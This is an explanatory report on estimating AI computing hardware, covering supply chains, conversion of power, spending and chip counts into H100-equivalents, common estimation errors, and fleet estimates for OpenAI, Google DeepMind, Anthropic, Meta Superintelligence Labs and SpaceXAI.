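# How much computing hardware AI labs and cloud providers need, and how to read their orders

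## Who buys AI computing hardware, and how it reaches them

Modern AI models run on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic the models need. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU). Google has its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. AI developers, cloud companies, governments and ordinary firms buy these chips or rent time on them, and the industry calls the resulting capacity *compute*. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That much power would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

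Regulators, competitors and safety researchers follow these purchases closely. Regulators watch partly because hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that officials can detect chips, count them and deny access to them, and that few companies make them; much the same is true of the cloud providers that rent them out. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and competition authorities have looked into the ties between AI developers and their cloud suppliers. Competitors watch because a rival's order limits how many users that rival can serve and how large a model it can train, and may also take scarce capacity off the market. Safety researchers watch because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, so orders give a rough early warning of advances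 in capability.

### What the chips do

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by large grids of weights, layer after layer. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a machine can do thousands at once. A GPU suits this work because it has thousands of simple cores, whereas an ordinary processor has a small number of fast, versatile ones.

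Large buyers rarely buy bare chips. A typical system in Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled unit, and fast networks can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs to work as a single computer. A chip count therefore gives only a rough idea of a buyer's computing power, especially because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed in 8-bit calculations.

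Developers use this hardware in three ways. **Training** sets the model's weights. The developer feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange their corrections constantly, which is why Heim and colleagues (2024) treated having the chips in one physical place as a requirement for training large systems.

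**Inference** means running the trained model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed, and a single answer takes little computing. The total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, and the work continues for as long as the product is on sale. A provider can spread inference over many sites.

**Research** covers what a developer tries before and between the big training runs, including small trial models, comparisons of data, and ideas that fail. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models. An estimate of a lab's needs based only on training its published models will therefore probably be far too low.

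The three kinds of work overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones, so much of the "training" is inference. The same GPU can do all three, and its operator can switch it from one to another without telling anyone. An order for GPUs is therefore weak evidence of how the buyer plans to use them.

### From designer to model user

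Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the companies that make them. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea make the wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. A packaging process called CoWoS then mounts the processor and memory close together on a shared base. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the product.

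A server maker builds the GPU into a server or a full rack. Hon Hai does this too, so one company can appear at two points in the chain. The hardware's owner installs the rack in a data centre, which another company may own, and connects it to power, cooling and the network. A cloud customer, such as an AI developer, then uses the machine remotely. Finally, a person types a question into a chatbot, or a company's software sends one.

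Money changes hands at each of these steps, and each payment or promise can leave its own record of an "order".

| Who orders from whom | Where the order can show up | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer from its suppliers | Designer's supply commitments | The eventual customer |
| Server maker, distributor or large cloud company from the designer | Designer's revenue, or customer advances if the buyer pays early | Often the owner and the place of installation |
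| Hardware owner from the server maker | Owner's capital spending | The split between chips, buildings and other equipment |
| Cloud customer from the hardware owner | Provider's backlog of signed contracts; customer's lease and purchase commitments | Usually the individual contract, inside a total |
| Model user from the developer | Developer's revenue | The hardware behind the answers |

Adding a chip designer's revenue to a cloud company's capital spending and an AI lab's rental commitments would count the same GPU three times, because all three cover the same machines. The records also have different dates, since the designer commits to memory and factory capacity long before a customer starts using the GPU.

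Nvidia discloses more about its commitments to suppliers than about its customers' orders. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, up from $119 billion three months before. It can cancel or reschedule some of them until it places firm orders. On the customer side, it reported only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come under contracts longer than a year. Most chip orders probably run for less than a year and are therefore left out, so the small figure does not mean that Nvidia lacked orders.

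Revenue figures by customer and country can also be misleading. In its report for the previous quarter, Nvidia (2026) separated direct customers, which buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, which buy through them. Three direct customers brought in 54% of revenue, but they may not be AI companies, because the category includes distributors and server makers. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, though the chips may go elsewhere. In its *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

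The largest deals between AI labs and cloud providers can be the hardest to find. The newsletter capefearadvisors observes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that suppliers' accounts never list the largest cloud arrangements of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separately. Outsiders see only a cloud company's total backlog and have to guess how much comes from each deal.

Google designs TPUs and installs them in its own data centres, so there is no sale to an outside owner to look up, and the hardware appears as part of Google's general spending. A tally based only on Nvidia's sales would miss this capacity. It would also undercount Anthropic's hardware, since Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs.

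### The buyers

*Frontier developer* here means one of the five developers with the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. A *trailing lab* develops general-purpose models with much less compute than those five. Examples include Mistral, Reflection, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which all appear among the model builders in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

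"Trailing" refers to hardware only. A developer with less compute can still have better models, because good data and better methods can make up for having less hardware, and a lot of hardware can be wasted. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet its revenue run rate (current revenue expressed as a yearly amount) rose from about $9 billion at the end of that year to more than $30 billion by April 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of model quality, but customers probably wouldn't have increased their spending so much if Anthropic's models were far worse than OpenAI's. Sorting developers by compute is still more useful than sorting them by model quality for understanding who orders hardware, and how much.

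The *hyperscalers* are the largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists these five. All except Meta run major cloud businesses that rent out part of their capacity. The hyperscalers also need chips for their own search, advertising and recommendation systems. Heim and colleagues include Apple and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, so two totals for "the hyperscalers" may not cover the same firms.

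*Neoclouds*, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia calls them "AI clouds". Since spring 2026, it has reported its sales to them combined with sales to industrial firms and other enterprises. The combined figure is about as large as the one for hyperscale customers, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from neoclouds.

Governments also buy hardware or pay others to build computing capacity. The industry calls it "sovereign" AI when a state wants capacity within its borders or under its control, and Nvidia (2026) cited South Korea as an example in its results for the quarter to July. Other public programmes buy computing time for university researchers. Ordinary companies use AI hardware too, such as banks that want help with customer support or drug makers that screen molecules. Some keep their own servers. Others rent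 from a cloud or pay for access to someone else's model, so they use accelerators without ordering any.

### Owners and users

Companies often run work on chips they don't own, under several kinds of contract. An *owner* buys the hardware and bears the loss if it ages faster than expected. A company that *leases* gets the use of particular machines or buildings for a fixed term, and normally records the obligation on its balance sheet once the lease begins. A company that *rents* from a cloud provider buys computing as a service, while the provider keeps control of the machines and may decide which ones to use. Customers can also *reserve* rented capacity in advance, often for a year or more, in return for a lower price or assured access. Those without a reservation are limited to what is available that day. A headline saying that a lab "buys" a huge number of chips may describe a reservation.

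OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI warns against assuming that either developer uses all of those clouds' capacity. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, a direct rival through its subsidiary SpaceXAI. SpaceX trains Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic, according to a passage from its share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

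A lab's spending on property and equipment may reflect little of the hardware it uses. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). An analyst who looked only at capital spending would mistake one of the world's largest users of compute for a minor customer. Chip suppliers can also help finance the hardware. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip company Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent.

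Anthropic rents most of its computing hardware, but that may change. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centres. For now, it owes its suppliers billions for compute, while its own customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to the company's margins if demand slows.

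Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get their compute from their parent companies, which have enormous fleets of chips and decide how much each lab may use. Because this allocation is internal, analysts have no sale to track, and Google or Meta can change it at any time. Epoch AI therefore gives wide ranges for both labs. Google's total purchases limit what DeepMind could use from the company's own fleet, but the same chips also serve cloud customers and Google's other products.

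Nvidia is sometimes a cloud customer as well as a hardware supplier, which makes orders harder to interpret. It rents cloud capacity for its own research. Under separate agreements, neoclouds buy Nvidia hardware and Nvidia promises to pay for cloud services that run on it, with the commitment shrinking as other customers take up the capacity. In August 2026, Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a planned campus in Ohio. In exchange, the site will house Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. So when Nvidia is the named customer in a neocloud's contract, it may only be committing to pay for capacity that no one else rents, and there may not be an eventual user yet.

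## Converting power, money and chip counts into one measure

Developers rarely publish a list of the chips they use. OpenAI has disclosed power in gigawatts, Anthropic's accounts are in dollars, and SpaceX has given chip counts for its Colossus data centres. To compare the three, an analyst has to convert these figures into one unit, usually H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e because a TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

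### From a chip count

> H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100 equivalents (H100e). A GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as 2.53 H100e.

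A mixed fleet needs a separate conversion for each kind of chip. According to SpaceX, Colossus 1 has about 200,000 Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 30,000 Blackwells. The Hoppers count as one H100e each and the Blackwells add about 76,000, for a total of about 276,000 H100e.

The main risk in this conversion is using the wrong speed from a chip's specification sheet. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. The H100e uses the "dense" speed, which is typically half as high. An analyst who divides a new chip's sparse speed by the H100's dense speed will overestimate the fleet's computing power by about a factor of two.

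Definitions also vary a little. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI progress, uses Total Processing Performance, the measure in American export rules. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, giving about 15,800 for the H100. Most current chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the two definitions usually agree. They may differ for a chip with no 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead.

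### From electrical power

> H100e = (IT power ÷ watts per installed chip) × H100e per chip

An installed chip needs far more power than its own rating. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its share of a server's power is 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment, for a total of 1,454 watts. The accounts of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, imply a similar figure. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, when nearly all of its new chips were H100s or H200s.

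Dividing power by the number of GPUs can also give a hint of which chips a company has. At the end of 2022, CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts, or only 588 watts per GPU, so it must have had mostly older and smaller chips.

Computing power per megawatt depends heavily on the chip generation, as these figures from Epoch AI's method show. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Watts per installed chip | H100e per megawatt |
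| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 | about 690 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | about 750 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 | about 1,210 |

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is the best case for this method because the company disclosed its capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. That power would have supported about 1.3 million H100e if every chip had been a Hopper, or about 2.3 million if every chip had been a GB200. Where the actual total falls in this range depends on the mix of chip generations.

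OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so Epoch AI estimates it from Nvidia's sales. OpenAI used mainly Nvidia chips in 2025 and rents most of them on contracts lasting several years, so chips added in one year stay in its fleet for the next few. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at about that time, weighted by power. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, a customer that added 100 megawatts is assumed to get 60 megawatts of the first and 40 of the second. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so about two-thirds of its fleet dated from 2025, when Blackwell chips were replacing Hoppers.

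The result is about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI gets the interval by repeating the calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges, and then cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of the results. For instance, rounding could put the disclosed power off by up to 50 megawatts either way, and the allowance for networking and other equipment could be anywhere from 0 to 35%. Epoch AI chose several of these ranges by judgement, so the interval is a careful estimate of Epoch AI's own uncertainty. Nobody has tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

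An analyst who doesn't know which chips a fleet contains can make a quick estimate by multiplying its power capacity by a typical ratio of H100e per megawatt. The OpenAI result implies a ratio of roughly 890, and Epoch AI estimates 864 for the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Applying the Abilene ratio to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 gives 734,000 H100e, about 6% below Epoch AI's more detailed estimate of 781,000. The ratio has to come from a fleet of about the same age, since newer chips do more per watt.

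### From spending

> H100e = spending run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

A year has 8,760 hours, so the bracketed term is the cost of renting one H100e for a year. The run rate has to be the pace of spending on the date of interest.

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimated the company's annual rate of cloud spending from reports by The Information, a technology news site. Those reports put Anthropic's spending on cloud computing at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth through both years would imply a rate of about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thought it more likely that growth was concentrated later in 2025, so it settled on $3.58 billion a year.

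The price took more guesswork. One-year rental rates for an H100 had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it had longer contracts and used cheaper TPU and Trainium chips, but its bill may have included services other than chip time. Epoch AI chose $1.95 per H100e-hour, or about $17,100 a year. Dividing $3.58 billion by that gives about 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

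We can now check the spending half of this sum against Anthropic's stock-market filing. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) relays a Reuters report that compute and infrastructure cost the company $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. That implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, so both press reports were close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the first half of 2025 at $2.334 billion, an average annual rate of $4.7 billion. For a company growing this fast, that average is consistent with an annual rate of about $3.6 billion in January.

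No such check exists for the price. The same run rate would mean about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50.

The spending method also works for OpenAI, which reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From spending, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from power. This agreement gives some support to both estimates because the electricity and spending figures come from separate records, but the spending estimate's interval, 1.14 to 2.41 million, is wide enough to fit many other power estimates. For the end of 2024, the two methods were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

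### Five common errors

A data centre uses electricity for cooling as well as computing, and loses some in distribution. Epoch AI assumes that the facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment, so an analyst who treats the facility's power as computing power will overstate the number of chips by 10% to 70%.

When a company reports both power and chip count, the watts per chip usually show whether the power figure covers the whole facility or only the IT equipment. If CoreWeave's 290 megawatts had been facility power, an overhead of only 20% would have left about 1,230 watts of IT power for each GPU. That is less than the servers alone need, so CoreWeave was almost certainly reporting IT power.

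OpenAI gave no chip count for its 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that the figure is IT power, which technology companies quote more often than facility power. If it were facility power, it would correspond to just over a million H100e, well below the 1.64 million that OpenAI's spending suggests.

Dividing a year's compute spending by the price of compute gives roughly the average fleet over the year. A fast-growing developer's fleet is much larger by December, so the yearly total understates its year-end run rate. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.381 billion. Subtracting that from the full-year total of $7.33 billion leaves about $2.95 billion for the last quarter. That is a run rate of $11.8 billion a year, about 60% above the full-year total.

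When spending is growing fast, a year's total understates the annual rate at year-end. This is easy to spot in quarterly accounts, where the last quarter will be far more than a quarter of the year's spending. Without quarterly accounts, an analyst can estimate the year-end rate from the growth between one year's total and the next. OpenAI's spending grew 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, and steady growth at that pace would put its annualized spending at the end of 2025 near $24 billion. Using the $16.3 billion total for 2025 instead would make the estimated fleet a third smaller.

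Counting every chip sold as a working chip overstates how much computing power is in use. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to first use, only about 16 million H100e were running. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. A short delay makes a large difference because sales were growing so quickly that the last few months made up a large share of all AI chips ever sold.

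Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a server maker. The chip may then spend weeks or months in assembly, transport, storage and installation. There is little hard evidence on how long this takes. In early 2025, CoreWeave described a gap of about three months between delivery and first revenue. It later said it had installed more than 50,000 chips "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI therefore assumes that CoreWeave's lag fell from a full quarter to about five weeks during 2025. It also argues that long delays become less plausible as purchases grow, because leaving a quarter's worth of chips idle would tie up billions of dollars.

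A typical lag can still be wrong for a particular period. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. An average also doesn't show how much installation times vary. In an example from Epoch AI, a third of chips start running almost immediately and the rest start a year later. If sales are growing rapidly, applying a one-year delay to every chip would undercount the working fleet, because it would leave out the third of the newest and largest shipments that is already running.

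If an estimate includes too many idle chips, it will tend to imply more power than the owner has in operation, or more revenue than the owner reports. Epoch AI tried the revenue test on CoreWeave. It assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, with customers paying for 80% of the hours, and arrived at $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

The lag applies only to purchases. Power in operation and rental bills should already reflect working machines, so an analyst who discounts them for the lag will underestimate the fleet. In the OpenAI calculation, the lag affects only the mix of chip generations, since a longer lag means fewer Blackwells.

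Converting a rental bill into H100e requires the price per H100e-hour, which can differ from the price per chip-hour. In an August 2025 survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, an hour on a long contract cost $1.30 for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so both chips cost about $1.30 per H100e-hour. Dividing a bill by $3.30 gives GB200-hours, and counting those as H100e-hours would miss 60% of the capacity.

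Companies that own their chips don't pay a cloud provider's margin, so market rental prices don't reflect their costs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's cost for its TPUs may be under $1 per H100e-hour.

The price of compute also depends on the length of the contract. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Sacra attributes $5 billion of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 to short-term capacity. Dividing the full $9.9 billion by a long-term contract price would make the fleet look much bigger than it was.

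Contracts that state both a payment and a number of chips show how much an estimate of chip numbers depends on the assumed rental price. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Converting the same payment at $1.50, a reasonable price for a long contract in 2025, would give 840,000 H100e. Part of the difference comes from the general rise in rental prices during 2026, so the assumed price has to match the date as well as the chip and the contract.

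The H100e measures a chip's peak speed, which overstates the useful work it does. In practice, chips are held up by delays in getting data from memory or from other chips, and they sometimes sit idle for lack of customers. Epoch AI's estimates cover the capacity available to a developer and do not account for idle time.

Rental prices show that buyers care about more than peak speed. An H200 has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, but in the 2025 survey it cost $1.60 an hour, compared with $1.30 for the H100, presumably because its memory is larger and faster.

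The gap can also widen over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. An estimate of agent capacity based on H100e would have missed much of that growth. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measures useful work more directly. Its benchmark replays the recorded work of coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt it draws. This kind of measure is better than H100e for estimating how many users a fleet can serve. But no comparable test covers a developer's whole fleet, so H100e remains the practical unit for comparing fleet sizes.

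### Which method to use

A count of working chips, by model and date, is the best evidence, because converting it requires only the ratings from the specification sheets. Such counts exist for some data centres but rarely for everything a developer uses. The number of chips in an order is weaker evidence, because it requires an estimate of the delay before deployment, and the chips may never be deployed.

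Power is the next best basis for an estimate, provided the figure covers the whole fleet, refers to capacity already in operation, and is probably IT power. Epoch AI prefers it for OpenAI because the company disclosed its capacity at specific dates, whereas estimating from spending requires guessing both the timing and the price. A power-based estimate can be useful even when the mix of chips is uncertain. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Trainium2 in Anthropic's 2025 power from 20% to 80%, its estimate fell by only 15%. Mistaking facility power for IT power could easily cause a larger error.

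Spending is most useful as a check on the other methods and when there is no power figure, as with Anthropic in 2024. It works best with quarterly accounts and known contract terms. Anthropic's filing has made its spending much clearer, but about half of a recent quarter's bill was at short-term prices, which makes it harder to choose one price for the whole fleet. An analyst could split the bill by type of contract and convert each part separately.

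If two methods give estimates that differ by more than their intervals allow, looking for one of the five errors is better than averaging the estimates, because averaging a correct estimate with one based on the wrong kind of power still gives a wrong result.

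## How much compute the five largest developers have

By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five largest AI developers together had computing power equal to about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably had the most, but the estimate for Google DeepMind is uncertain enough that it may have had more. The table gives each developer's compute in millions of H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Starting point of the 2025 estimate |
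| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimate of Google's chips, times an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power estimate in a leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimate of Meta's chips, times an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Chip counts disclosed by SpaceX |

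Only the estimates for OpenAI and SpaceXAI start from the companies' own figures. Nobody outside these companies has measured a whole fleet. Satellite imagery comes closest to a measurement, and it can show how far construction has progressed at a single site.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ slightly in what they cover. Cloud providers sell access to both companies' models. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, so its total includes that computing, which probably makes up about a tenth of it. Microsoft paid for the chips it used to sell OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably exclude those chips. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e.

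### Anthropic

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity on a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors in April 2026 that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The lower end also covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power.

Anthropic uses several kinds of chips, so the conversion from power to H100e depends on the mix. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 52% of the power, at about 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs accounted for the rest, at about 977. The average is 865.

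> 1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt = 1.19 million H100e

Some of this capacity is visible from outside. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably served Anthropic too, though the evidence for that is weaker. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e of Trainium2.

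The power calculation gives about 545,000 H100e for the Trainium2 part of the fleet, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI used Project Rainier to choose the 52% share, so some agreement is expected. The estimate for the other roughly 650,000 H100e, in GPUs and TPUs, still depends on OpenAI's memo.

Anthropic's spending is a more independent check on the total. Its accounts imply that it was spending about $11.8 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. At $1.30 per H100e-hour, a typical price for a long contract that summer, this would pay for about 1.04 million H100e. The true figure may be higher, because Trainium and TPU capacity tends to be cheaper, or lower, because the bill covers more than chip time. The estimate is close enough to 1.19 million to make a large error in the memo less likely.

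The same accounts help explain a discrepancy that Epoch AI points out. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending for 2025 at only 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo said Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose steeply late in the year, so by December it was probably closer to half of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain much of the remaining gap.

### Google DeepMind

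Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of them TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running, which leaves a working fleet of 3.42 million H100 equivalents. Estimating how much of that fleet served DeepMind is harder.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind. The cloud half serves businesses that pay to use DeepMind's Gemini models, as well as outside customers such as Anthropic that rent chips. The internal half supports DeepMind's research, its training runs and the Gemini chatbot, as well as search, advertising, maps and translation.

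> (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46% of Google's working fleet

Business use of Gemini probably took less than 1 million H100e of the cloud half's 1.6 to 2 million. The argument is that Anthropic sells more AI to businesses than Google does, and Anthropic's whole inference capacity was probably below 1 million H100e.

For the internal half, Epoch AI uses a line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on central activities, mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. DeepMind also pays less for computing because it mainly uses Google's own chips. This suggests that DeepMind's research fleet was about as large as OpenAI's, but the comparison is weak because Alphabet doesn't say how much of the $16.8 billion it spent on chips.

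The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half of the compute served the cloud and 40% went to training, only 10% would be left for the Gemini chatbot and Google's other internal uses of AI.

Epoch AI puts DeepMind's overall share between 32% and 67%, and says that choosing it took "significant guesswork". The size of the working fleet is also uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about 4 million H100e, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. With that figure and the same 46% share, DeepMind would have had about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI.

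### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta has a similar problem, because much of its hardware runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. These models are also large, and Meta credits them with much of its advertising growth.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 1.72 million running. It assigns 52% of the running chips, about 890,000 H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 for capacity rented from cloud providers. The published total of 996,000 is slightly more than the sum of these two figures because each figure is the median of a separate distribution.

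The 52% comes from a few indirect clues. Industry analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommender systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Meta then spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share may have risen by December.

Meta also said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Recommender systems could still have received a minority of the chips, because the core business also needs buildings and equipment that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went on AI and 51% went to the core business. If the 30% that wasn't for AI all belonged to the core business, recommender systems would get the other 21% of the core business's 51%, which is less than a third of the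 AI spending. Meta's statement therefore does little to narrow Epoch AI's range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share.

The evidence on rented capacity is better. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in late 2025, including one with CoreWeave, but little of the capacity seems to have been running by the end of the year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $2 billion in revenue and reported that only two customers each accounted for more than 10% of it. These were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have been paying CoreWeave less than $800 million a year, about a third of what it would eventually pay annually under the contract. Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025.

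### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI has the smallest fleet of the five and the narrowest interval. SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceXAI had both to itself until May 2026. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200 chips, or 278,000 H100e, which brought the total to 554,000 H100e.

The main uncertainty is when the second phase of Colossus 2 started running. It contains another 110,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images suggests that these chips were not yet running in January 2026, but Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that some were in use by the end of December 2025. This is why the interval extends further above the central estimate than below it.

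SpaceXAI also uses some smaller sites and rented capacity. In 2024, it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. SpaceX's share prospectus combines cloud spending with other infrastructure costs, so it gives only a rough limit on cloud spending. Epoch AI estimates that cloud spending in 2025 was $1 billion to $2 billion, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e for the year at $2 an hour each. Its central estimate for the smaller sites and rented capacity combined is 61,000 H100e.

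### The five developers' share of the world's compute

About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and first use. The five developers had 6.1 million of these, or 38%. Using the larger estimate of Google's working fleet would raise their share to 40%.

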